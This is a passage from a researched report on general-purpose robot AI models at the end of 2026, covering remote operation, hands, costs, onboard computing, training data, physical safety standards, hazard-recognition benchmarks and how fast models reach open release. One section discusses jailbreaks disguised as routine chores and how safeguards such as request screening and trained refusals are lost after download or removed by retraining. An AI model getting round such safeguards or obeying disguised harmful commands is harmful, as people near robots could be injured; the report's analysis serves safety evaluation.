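The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Owners can arrange for a 1X employee to steer NEO remotely through chores it can't do alone. This may be a sensible way to start, because the chore gets done and 1X gets a recording to train on. But remote steering makes demonstrations hard to interpret. When a Wall Street Journal journalist tried NEO that autumn, a person was steering it during every task.

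If a remote operator steers the robot the whole time, the household is in effect hiring a cleaner who works slowly through a machine. Remote operation saves labour only if one operator can serve many homes, which requires the robot to do most of its work alone and stop safely while it waits for help. A useful report on home robots would therefore give the minutes of remote steering per hour of work. π0.5's tests in three unfamiliar homes were shorter and gave partial credit, so they can't be used to estimate that figure.

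### Hands and touch

The skin on the palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. They register pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping, often before a person sees anything move. Most VLAs receive no touch data and rely on camera images and joint readings.

Joint readings contain some information about touch. If a finger stops before it reaches the target its motors are pushing it towards, something is in the way. But this works poorly for light contact, because friction in the gears can hide a small force. Cameras help when they can see the contact, but a five-fingered hand often blocks the view.

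Hands with more fingers are also harder to control. A two-fingered gripper has one degree of freedom, its opening, while the SharpaWave hand on Apollo 2 has 22. Gemini Robotics 2 was much less reliable with that hand than with two-fingered grippers, though the tasks were different. A company that needs a robot to work reliably today has good reason to choose a gripper and redesign the container or part to suit it.

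### Speed, batteries and wear

Humanoid robots in factories were still slower than people in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Google reports a speed gain of 20 to 30% for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which would shorten a one-minute task to between 46 and 50 seconds. That is useful, but not enough to match a person who works two or three times as fast.

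Part of the slowness comes from the software, since the arm sits idle whenever the policy pauses to compute. Part of it is deliberate, because operators record demonstrations slowly and a faster arm hits harder when it makes a mistake. Doubling an arm's speed quadruples the energy of a collision.

A walking robot must also carry its power supply, while an arm bolted to the floor can run from a cable. Humanoid Intel lists the first Apollo at 73 kilograms, with a payload of 25 kilograms and a battery life of four hours, so it needs a fresh battery halfway through an eight-hour shift. If it had to stop and charge for an hour instead, it could work at most 80% of the time. UBTech's Walker S2 changes its own battery in about three minutes.

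Hands and wrists wear out fastest because their small motors, thin cables and gears absorb repeated impacts. At BMW, the most frequent hardware failure in Figure's robots was in the forearm, where the wrist motors and electronics were packed tightly together. Figure redesigned the electronics for Figure 03.

A robot working two shifts a day, five days a week, runs for about 4,000 hours a year. Figure 02's 1,250 hours at BMW equal less than four months on that schedule. Few companies have published how long a robot hand lasts or what a repair costs, and a pilot with only a few robots is too small to measure either.

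### What an hour of robot work costs

Apptronik aims to keep the total cost of Apollo's parts below $50,000 and to avoid relying on single suppliers, according to Sacra. Chinese makers have an advantage because local suppliers have cut the cost of standard parts by 40 to 60%. Unitree's R1, a small humanoid, started at $5,900 in 2025, though without hands that could do much useful work.

A humanoid's purchase price matters less than it seems. A robot that costs $100,000 and lasts three years at 4,000 hours a year would cost $8.33 an hour. If it failed 38 times a shift and a worker who costs $30 an hour spent two minutes on each failure, the labor would add $4.80 an hour. At a success rate of 99.9%, that labor would add only 12 cents an hour.

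A slower robot raises the whole cost proportionally. If it works half as fast as a person, matching an hour of human output costs about $26 at a 96% success rate and $17 at 99.9%. These figures use invented prices and leave out repairs, electricity and the engineers who set up the task. They suggest that halving the time per pick would save more money than cutting the purchase price by 40%. The calculation also explains why renting appeals to customers such as GXO, who pay for use while the maker bears more of the risk that the robot breaks or turns out to be slow.

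### Computing on the robot

The success rates of published VLAs often depend on a computer that doesn't fit inside the robot. π0's timings were measured on a desktop graphics card and GR00T N1's on a data-centre processor. DreamZero needs two data-centre processors. SONIC runs on the robot itself, but it only controls balance and movement.

Power is the main obstacle. A desktop card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts. A humanoid whose 2-kilowatt-hour battery lasts four hours uses 500 watts on average. Adding the card at full load would cut the battery life to 2.1 hours. With NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that draws up to 130 watts, the battery would last 3.2 hours. But Thor moves data between memory and processor several times more slowly than the desktop card, and it has to read all of a large model's weights on every pass, so the model would also run more slowly.

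Developers have several ways around these limits, each with a drawback. They can put the computer next to the robot or in the cloud, as with Google's first Gemini Robotics, but a weak wireless connection will then interrupt the work. They can also shrink the model. Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its local model, On-Device 2, can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data, but the model's success rate of about 76% on one such robot is low for unattended work.

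The balance controller has to stay on board in any case, because a humanoid would fall over if the network failed.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, expects humanoids to remain clumsy for a long time. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because videos of people working do not show how hard they press or what they feel. Brooks adds that learning systems for speech and images succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and prepare those signals, which nobody has done for touch.

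Brooks cites an experiment in which a person lights a match, first normally and then with numbed fingertips. The second attempt succeeds but takes about four times as long, which shows how much people rely on touch. Touch may therefore matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible.

The results of 2026 fit that reading fairly well. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses tongs and unties bows. The strongest version of the argument, that such skills are impossible without touch, is therefore wrong for a growing number of tasks. But many of the low scores are on tasks where contact is hard to see. GPT-6 Astra never managed to insert a plug, and Google's robots still fail more than half the time with trousers and ziplock bags.

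None of these tests isolates the effect of touch. To do that, researchers would have to train the same hand on the same task with and without readings from its fingertips, and compare speed as well as success. Rao of Google DeepMind sees it as a main obstacle that robots learn from their mistakes more slowly than people do, and a better sensor would not by itself change that.

### How large is the data gap?

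Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is 876 million hours of reading day and night. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 trained on a total of about 436,500 hours of recordings, or 50 years. By this measure, the language model still has about 2,000 times as much training data.

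The measure is rough, since an hour of reading and an hour of folding shirts provide different information. A VLA also doesn't need robot data to learn what a sink is, because its vision-language model can already recognize one. Xiaomi's tests suggest that robots can learn useful skills from far less than 100,000 years of data. Its model reached 75% success in unseen rooms with 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, a little over two years. But by then each doubling of the data was adding only a few percentage points, and going from 75% to 99.9% may require a different kind of data.

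Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, accepts that data is the problem but objects to replacing robot data with cheaper substitutes. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine compares simulation, human video and handheld grippers to a spork, which serves as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well. Levine argues that robots should learn mainly from robot data, with the other sources as a supplement. In Levine's view, developers can start with enough data to make robots useful, then collect the rest as the robots work.

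Physical Intelligence's own experiments support part of this, since human recordings improved π0.5 only after it had trained on a wide range of robot data. The results from Xiaomi and NVIDIA are evidence against it, because performance kept rising with substitutes for robot data supplying most of the training data. Both companies still added robot recordings at a later stage, so the disagreement is now mostly about how much of the data should come from robots.

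Robots can also learn on the job on a small scale. The π\*0.6 robots more than doubled their espresso output through practice and corrections. The CLIFT method turned failures during deployment into new training examples for Google's On-Device model, which became nearly perfect at several precise tasks after two rounds. But Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that models still need specific training for most complex tasks.

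Goldberg's proposal is closer to Levine's than the dispute suggests. Goldberg wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots reliable enough to sell, then collect data as the robots work. The two differ mainly on how much of the first working robot should be learned. The bracket trial doesn't settle that question, because a learned policy did the picking but engineers chose a single, well-defined job for it.

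Companies currently pay to collect training data that their robots cannot yet gather through commercial work. Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin where Apollo 2 robots collect training data with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Google also uses Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes from camera images and to run thousands of practice attempts in them. 智东西 adds that Argon analyses videos of failed attempts, suggests causes and tests remedies in simulation and on real robots. This could reduce the number of real recordings each new task needs, although Google has not said by how much.

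If GXO took all 1,000 Apollo robots and ran each for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would record 4 million hours annually, about nine times GR00T 2's total. At that rate it would need 219 years to reach Goldberg's figure, while a million robots working the same hours would need 80 days. But a fleet that sorts brackets all day records nearly the same movement over and over, and RT-1's tests had already shown how much a lack of variety can hurt a model's performance. How much a working fleet adds to a general model will depend heavily on how many different jobs its owners can find for it.

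## Physical safety of robots run by general models

A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a factory robot that drops brackets, but not for a household robot that spills hot soup on a child. To carry soup safely near a child, the machine has to limit its force and speed, and the model has to recognise the danger. The robot also has to stay safe when someone deliberately tries to misuse it. A robot can do well on one of these three requirements and badly on the others, and each needs largely different tests.

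### Force, speed and distance

The oldest protections work regardless of how well the robot understands its surroundings. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), which tests language models that direct a humanoid, takes its rules from ISO 10218-2:2025, part of the International Organization for Standardization's current standard for industrial robots. The robot must slow down when a person is near, stop when the person comes too close, and stay inside a set workspace. It must also stop if its camera disconnects, and shut down safely when its battery runs low.

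How close is too close depends on how far the person and the robot can move before the robot has stopped:

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C$$

v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for measurement errors, and the figures below omit it. One example is a robot that moves at 0.5 metres a second and stops within 0.3 seconds, over 7.5 centimetres.

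| Reaction time | Person walking, 1.6 m/s | Child running, 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 s | 2.7 m | 4.5 m |

A language model that needs a second to react would have to stop the robot whenever anyone was in the same small kitchen. Fast, simple sensors and circuits are better suited to protecting people nearby. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, one rule cuts the robot's maximum speed to 30% when a person is less than a metre away, as measured by a depth camera without a safety rating. The robot stops if it loses the camera, but it would not stop if a working camera misjudged the distance, so the set-up is suitable for testing language models but not for protecting people.

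These rules deal with a robot that hits or crushes someone. Soup at 70 °C can cause a serious burn in about a second, however gently the arm moves, and an emergency stop can spill it. When the robot brakes at a rate a, the soup's surface tends towards a slope of a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s². Stopping from 0.5 metres a second in 0.3 seconds would raise the soup by about 1.4 centimetres at the edge of a 16-centimetre bowl. Stopping in 0.1 seconds would raise it by about 4 centimetres, enough to spill some of a full bowl. A faster stop therefore protects the child better from the arm but makes a spill more likely.

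### Why certification fits badly

To certify a conventional robot, engineers describe its task and workplace, list the hazards, and show that a safety function covers each of them. The method works well for an arm that repeats a programmed path. Engineers also calculate how often each safety function could fail dangerously, using known failure rates for sensors, relays and duplicated circuits. A common requirement for robots, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

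Nobody can list a VLA's movements in advance, because they depend on the camera images, the wording of the request and, with flow matching, random noise. Testing can't easily show that the robot is safe either. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A single robot running continuously would need 342 years, and the 1,000 Apollo robots that GXO may order would need nine months at 4,000 hours a year each. The count would have to start again after an update to the weights.

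Engineers can avoid certifying the model by building a small conventional safety system around it that cuts the power when something goes wrong. An arm bolted to a table then locks its brakes and stays in place, but a two-legged robot falls over. The first Apollo, a two-legged robot, weighs 73 kilograms. If its power were cut while it was carrying a bowl of soup beside a child, it would fall and spill the soup next to the child. Crouching or putting the bowl down first would be safer, but both require working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

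### Standards and law at the end of 2026

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not solve this problem. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. Self-balancing machines were already working in industry when ISO wrote the proposal.

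The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry (ISS, *ISO/WD 25785-1*). A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft, with consultation under way. National standards bodies still have to comment and vote on a later draft before publication. Work on adopting it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to the German standards institute's entry (DIN, *prEN ISO 25785-1*).

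The draft standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover household robots even when it is finished. ISO refers makers of those robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part, on fitting the robots it covers into particular applications, is to follow.

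Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, explains that a machine with AI that affects safety, such as a vision system that detects people, could have fallen under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act.

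In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed requirements to product-specific laws. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robots sold from January 2027 may therefore come under the new machinery rules for up to 18 months before the AI requirements take effect. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, a manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

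The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only provides automation or convenience. Software that stops the arm when it detects a child would clearly qualify. A VLA sold only for carrying dishes might not, even though the robot's movements could cause a spill. The general machinery rules would still apply to the robot as a whole.

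### Can the model recognise the danger?

A force limit works the same way whether a robot is carrying hot soup or cold, so the model has to account for the difference. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series tests this kind of judgment. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first test, with 500,000 situations and three million instructions drawn partly from hospital injury reports. The researchers also generated "constitutions", written rules that a model receives along with its instructions. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the desired answers.

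Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. One of their examples is close to the soup: a model should know not to hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. The benchmark has three parts:

- ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model understands how likely and how serious an injury is.
- ASIMOV-Constraints tests whether it obeys limits for a particular robot, such as a maximum force or reach.
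- ASIMOV-Video tests whether it notices a danger as it develops.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises the results. Every leading model of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images. Models understood danger better in text than in video, and small models that could run on a robot did worse than large ones in the cloud. A model might correctly answer that hot soup is dangerous near children, then miss the child in the camera image. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers found that training a model to reason explicitly about a robot's limits improved its results.

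ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, tests a reasoning model that directs a VLA. Parada explains that the model should refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. In the soup example, it might ask an adult to move the child before it tells the VLA to walk. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person is near and restarts it once the area is clear.

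Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls the feature that stops the robot for people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes users responsible for operating their equipment safely. It compares the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. On a strict reading, this ban could cover carrying hot soup past a child.

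### Checks between the model and the motors

Other software can check the model's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several such systems. Safety Chip compares these actions with rules about their order, blocks violations and prompts the model for another plan. For the soup, a rule might require the robot to confirm that the path is clear before it lifts the bowl. RoboSafe also takes recent actions into account. CORE works closer to the motors. It marks unsafe areas in the camera image and filters the controller's commands to keep the robot out of them.

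*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes an especially strict separation between the models and the robots' controls. Language and vision models interpret the scene and propose a path, but they can't move the robots. A separate program has to approve every velocity command, using reachability analysis to calculate where the robots and obstacles could be in the next few moments. The researchers tested the system on a four-legged robot and a small vehicle, once with a clear path and once with a person moving through the space. They kept an emergency stop within reach and caution that their precautions are not a safety certification.

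While a flow-matching policy turns noise into an action chunk, software can also steer each step away from a hazard, much as real-time chunking steers it towards the previous chunk. The arm can then move around a child instead of stopping and perhaps spilling soup it is carrying. Unlike a filter, which can reject an unsafe movement outright, this steering only makes a safe movement more likely.

All these checks can detect only hazards that appear in their measurements. A program that measures only distances and velocities will approve a smooth path that carries an overfull bowl over the child's head.

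### When someone tries to misuse the robot

A model that recognises an openly dangerous request may miss the danger when someone disguises it. A jailbreak is an instruction meant to get round a model's safeguards, for example by making a harmful action sound like a routine chore. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test for robots. According to 凤凰网, it contains hundreds of prompts disguised as normal requests, covering dozens of types of situation.

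Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Both scores are for models that reason and plan, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the action model that Google DeepMind introduced the same day. They therefore don't show what the action model would do if someone bypassed the planner and gave it a harmful command directly.

It is also unclear which test produced the scores. 凤凰网 presents them as results on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. The two models also differ in more than their safety training, since ER 2 derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from an earlier generation.

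The improvement is still large, with failures down from 18% to 0.5%. If the test had 400 prompts, 99.5% resistance would mean two failures, and the true rate could be between 98.2% and 99.9%. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. With an 18% chance per attempt, ten attempts would give an 86% chance. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure. The risk depends partly on whether anyone can notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

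### What remains after a download

A company that hosts a model can see repeated attempts to misuse it and block the account. It can also screen requests, add its own safety rules to every prompt and correct a weakness for all users at once. Google offers ER 2 this way, but limits Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners. Once someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on a private computer, the developer no longer controls any of these measures.

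| Safeguard | Where it sits | After download | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limits, emergency stop, certified sensors | Robot | Remain, if the robot has them | Remain |
| Filters on motor commands | Separate software | Remain only if the owner installs them | The same |
| Written safety rules | Prompt | Owner can delete them | The same |
| Request screening, monitoring, account blocks | Hosted service | Gone | Gone |
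| Trained caution and refusals | Weights | Remain at first | May weaken or disappear |

Hardware limits are the most durable safeguards because they don't depend on the model. An open release doesn't remove them, but whether a user has them depends on the robot. A factory arm may have certified brakes and sensors, while a hobby arm running the same weights may have no safeguard except unplugging it. The owner can also disable protections the manufacturer installed, though that takes more effort than deleting a safety instruction from a prompt.

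Safety training in the weights is harder to rely on, because nearly everyone who downloads a VLA retrains it for their own robot. GR00T N1, for example, lost a two-handed skill after training on right-handed tasks. Caution around children could accidentally be lost in the same way if the new demonstrations never include a child. Someone can also remove it deliberately by choosing training examples for that purpose. Many VLAs have little such caution to begin with, because they output only joint targets and can't explain that a request is dangerous or ask for help.

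Running a model locally has a safety advantage because a lost connection can't interrupt the robot mid-task. But the models small enough to run on a robot performed worse on ASIMOV-2.0 than the larger ones. Owners can compensate by adding a hosted planner, which makes the robot depend on the network again, or by fitting a separate command filter.

Because ASIMOV-Jailbreak is open source, a laboratory could test a planning model before and after retraining to see whether its resistance had dropped. That would catch accidental damage, but someone who retrained the model to misuse it would have no reason to run the test.

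## How robot models reach open release, and how fast

Few robot models are downloadable when they first appear. Most first become available in more limited ways, and some never become available at all. The release lag is the time from the first demonstration of a capability to the release of downloadable weights that provide it.

### Stages of release

A developer usually starts with a demonstration, publishing videos and sometimes success rates. Under partner access, selected companies can then try the model on their own robots. Through a hosted service, more customers can send images and instructions over the network and get back plans or movements, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run or retrain the model. A full release adds the training data and code, so outsiders can check what the model learned from and train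 a changed version from scratch.

| Stage | Examples at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Figure's Helix 02 |
| Partner access | Gemini Robotics 2, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 |
| Hosted service | Gemini Robotics ER 2, Physical Intelligence's newest models |
| Open weights | π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7, LingBot-VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
| Weights, data and training code | OpenVLA, SmolVLA |

Google uses two of these stages at once. Parada announced in July that any developer could use the reasoning model ER 2 through Google AI Studio, but that only early-access partners would get the models that move the robot. On-Device 2 is one of the restricted models, so a model can run on the robot's own computer without being open.

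Physical Intelligence opened a hosted service in October. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload recordings of their robot, the company fine-tunes a model on them, and the model then sends movement commands to the robot from the cloud. Almond, a small robot maker, spent four days improving a model this way. Its two-armed robot now removes rough edges from spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. Some early users had trouble with their network connections. Physical Intelligence doesn't name the model behind the service, so customers can't tell whether they are getting π0.7 or something newer.

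### What the licences allow

GR00T N1.7 is listed under two different licences. NVIDIA's guide lists Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows nearly any use, as do Kadam and Parsa. But the model card on Hugging Face puts the weights under the NVIDIA Open Model License. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, Hugging Face user hrayo712 asked NVIDIA to explain the mismatch. Most likely, Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own licence covers the weights.

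Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's licence both allow commercial use and modified versions, so the difference is small for most users. But NVIDIA's licence has extra conditions. A user loses all rights to the model by disabling a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one, or by suing anyone on the grounds that the model infringes a copyright or patent. NVIDIA can also change the terms to comply with new laws, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. Apache 2.0 has no rule about guardrails. NVIDIA's rule gives the company grounds for legal action if someone removes a guardrail, but doesn't physically stop anyone from removing it.

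The licence for GR00T N1, N1.5 and N1.6 prohibited commercial use, according to *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, a third-party package built on N1.7. However, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* describes NVIDIA's licences as permissive. If the package's description is right, N1.7 was the first version that companies could use commercially.

Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* lists the licence for its copy of π0.5 as "gemma", the terms Google set for its Gemma language models. π0 was built on PaliGemma, which contains a Gemma model, so Google's terms probably came with it. Anyone planning a product therefore has to check the licences of both the robot model and the underlying vision-language model.

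### How long the same model takes

The table shows how long developers took to release a model's weights after presenting the model. Physical Intelligence's announcement dates come from the list on its website.

| Model | First shown | Weights available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 31 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 3 months |
| π0.5 | 22 April 2025 | September 2025 | About 5 months |
| π\*0.6 | 17 November 2025 | None announced | Over 12 months so far |
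| π0.7 | 16 April 2026 | None announced | Over 7 months so far |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | March 2025 | None |
| GR00T N1.6 | September 2025 | By January 2026 | At most 3 months |
| GR00T N1.7 | March 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 1 month |
| GR00T 2 | March 2026, as GR00T N2 | Due in December 2026 | About 9 months |

Physical Intelligence released its first two models within months but has not released the later ones. Its public model collection, *openpi*, contains π0, a version of π0 with FAST tokens, and π0.5. The October announcement also lists π0 and π0.5 as the models that developers can adapt themselves.

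The two released models had an average lag of four months, but this average excludes the two that the company has not released. Across all four, the median lag is already more than six months and will grow if π0.7 stays closed.

NVIDIA has usually been faster. It announced N1.6 in 2025 as "available soon" and listed it among the models on Hugging Face early the next year. NVIDIA (2026) released the N1.7 weights in April as an early-access version.

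GR00T 2 will take longer to reach open release if the count starts with the first preview. GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI* reports that GR00T N2 ranked first on RoboArena when Jensen Huang previewed it, so NVIDIA could already run it on real robots in the spring. If NVIDIA releases the weights in December as planned, the lag will be three to eight weeks from the full presentation on 9 November. According to 易, NVIDIA has already released 100,000 hours of first-person human video, about a quarter of what it used for training.

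### How long an open model takes to catch up

A closed model's abilities can also become available when someone else releases an open model that matches it. Measuring how long this takes requires a fair test of both models, and few such tests exist.

OpenVLA is the clearest case of an open model catching up with a closed one. In June 2024 it matched or beat RT-2-X, which Google had presented eight months earlier, in October 2023. The test was possible only because Google gave OpenVLA's developers access to RT-2-X.

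The lag was shorter for π0. OpenVLA-OFT beat π0 on a two-armed ALOHA robot in February 2025, four months after Physical Intelligence first showed π0. By then, π0's weights were also available, which made a direct comparison easy. The comparison covered only a few tasks, each with its own training demonstrations, so it did not show that OpenVLA-OFT could match everything π0 could do.

For the newest closed models, the lag is unknown. *XPolicyLab* includes leaderboards from August 2026 for two simulated benchmarks and one set of real-robot tests. No Google model appears in any of the top tens, and neither does π0.7. On the real robots, each model attempted 18 tasks ten times on two-armed set-ups:

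| Model | First shown | Successes in 180 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 23 (12.8%) | 9–18% |
| InternVLA-A1 | January 2026 | 13 (7.2%) | 4–12% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February 2026 | 7 (3.9%) | 2–8% |
| π0 | October 2024 | 3 (1.7%) | 1–5% |

A 16-month-old model did best in this test, ahead of several newer open ones. This suggests that how often models are released is a poor guide to how fast open models improve on real robots. Open models may still be improving, since Xiaomi's next model did twice as well as π0.5 in simulation. Results also vary a lot between tests. DM0 led RoboChallenge in February with a success rate of 37.3%, but failed all 180 attempts in this test.

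π0.5 is therefore the best-supported choice as the nearest open model for robot arms, and GR00T N1.7 is the obvious candidate for humanoids. GR00T 2 could replace both. NVIDIA's results for it look much stronger, but outsiders haven't yet been able to test them.

The gap between open VLAs and closed general models is easier to see. GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of its attempts on RoboLab-120, according to 易, while π0.5 scored 28.0% on RoboLab. 易 also says that Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. The best VLA on XPolicyLab's list for that benchmark, G0.5, scored 14.9%, although the sets of tasks may differ. The closed models are slower, however. Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision, about 150 times as long as the fast version of GR00T 2 takes to compute a chunk of actions.

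### What a download leaves out

A release may omit part of what the developer demonstrated. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, Physical Intelligence released π0.5 without the part that predicts subtasks. A person who downloads π0.5 can tell it to pick up a pillow, but needs another model to determine that the pillow comes next. A general language model could probably do this now, though someone would have to connect the two models and test them together.

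The model also has to be adapted to its new robot. When it released π0, Physical Intelligence (2025) recommended training it on 1 to 20 hours of the user's own recordings for a new task. It warned that the model had been developed for the company's own robots and "may or may not work for you". But ready-made versions for two common research robots worked in laboratories that had supplied no training data.

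Later figures vary widely and are hard to compare. NVIDIA's guide to GR00T N1.7 uses 400 demonstrations to teach a simulated humanoid to put an apple on a plate. Recording them at a minute each would take almost seven hours. GR00T 2 did well on new tasks with only five demonstrations of each.

GR00T 2's figure leaves out some of the work. 易 notes that the robot still needs general recordings of its own movements. Once it has those, demonstrations can come from a person or a handheld gripper. The model learned from people how to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and succeeded 65% of the time. It assembled a toy truck 60% of the time when the only demonstrations came from a handheld gripper.

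Computing hardware is a smaller obstacle than it was for OpenVLA in 2024. According to the *openpi* instructions, running a model requires more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, and low-rank fine-tuning requires more than 22.5. A top consumer card from 2022 has 24 gigabytes. Fine-tuning all the weights requires more than 70 gigabytes, so it needs a data-centre processor.

Then someone has to connect the model to the robot. If a program sends the colours of an image in the wrong order or reverses the gripper's scale, the robot may fail without any error message. In the XPolicyLab study, six engineers connected π0.5 to a simulated benchmark. This took more than five hours from scratch, about two hours with XPolicyLab's common format, and about 30 minutes with a coding agent that followed prepared instructions. The study was small, and part of the gain may come from practice because the engineers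 did the same job three times, although the researchers varied the order. On a real robot, someone also has to mount cameras and calibrate motors, which a coding agent cannot do.

### A home set-up for about €530

SmolVLA is an example of a robot model developed and run at low cost. Kadam and Parsa describe it as a model with 0.45 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card or even an ordinary processor. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 0.9 gigabytes. It was trained on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had recorded with the SO-100 arm and shared online. The datasets average 48 episodes each, about what one person can record in an afternoon.

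A beginner needs two arms, a leader and a follower. The table uses the price Cadene and colleagues give for an SO-100 or SO-101. The other two prices are rough assumptions.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two arms at €225 | €450 |
| Two webcams | €60 |
| Ten hours on a rented graphics processor | €20 |
| SmolVLA and the LeRobot software | Free |
| Total, without a computer | €530 |

Suppose a user wants a robot to put a toy brick in a box. The user fixes one camera above the table and one at the side, then records 50 demonstrations with LeRobot, which stores the images and joint positions. Recording takes 50 minutes if each demonstration takes half a minute and resetting the brick takes another half. The user then fine-tunes SmolVLA on this data overnight. The next day, the robot attempts the task repeatedly while the user counts the successes.

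If a model fails too often, the user can train a larger one on the same recordings. *openpi* and GR00T N1.7 both use LeRobot's data format. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026) describes work to add GR00T 1.7 to LeRobot. Hugging Face's page for π0.5 lists 328 versions that users have trained further, which suggests that people do more with these models than download them.

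This is enough for learning, teaching and research, but not for housework. The SO-101 stands on a table, and with five joints it can't hold an object at every angle. Even Google's On-Device 2 succeeded only about half the time with this arm, and a much better model wouldn't remove the arm's physical limits.

### What shortens the lag

Chinese companies have added many open models, including LingBot-VLA in January 2026 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February. Their test results so far are modest, but the models give other laboratories a starting point that doesn't depend on Google or Physical Intelligence. A company that builds robots also has a reason to give its model away, because it can earn money by selling the robots.

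NVIDIA has a similar reason, since it sells the processors. It explained in its January announcement that open models let developers skip the expensive first stage of training. Developers can then start building robots sooner, and many will need NVIDIA's hardware. The guide to N1.7 uses NVIDIA software for nearly every step and ends with a policy running on an NVIDIA robot computer. Further releases are therefore likely as long as NVIDIA earns more from chips than it could from selling models.

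Published methods also let a laboratory with enough robots reproduce part of a closed model's ability before any weights are released. Physical Intelligence kept π\*0.6 closed but described how it learns from practice, and another group later improved the open π0 with practice on up to 96 robots.

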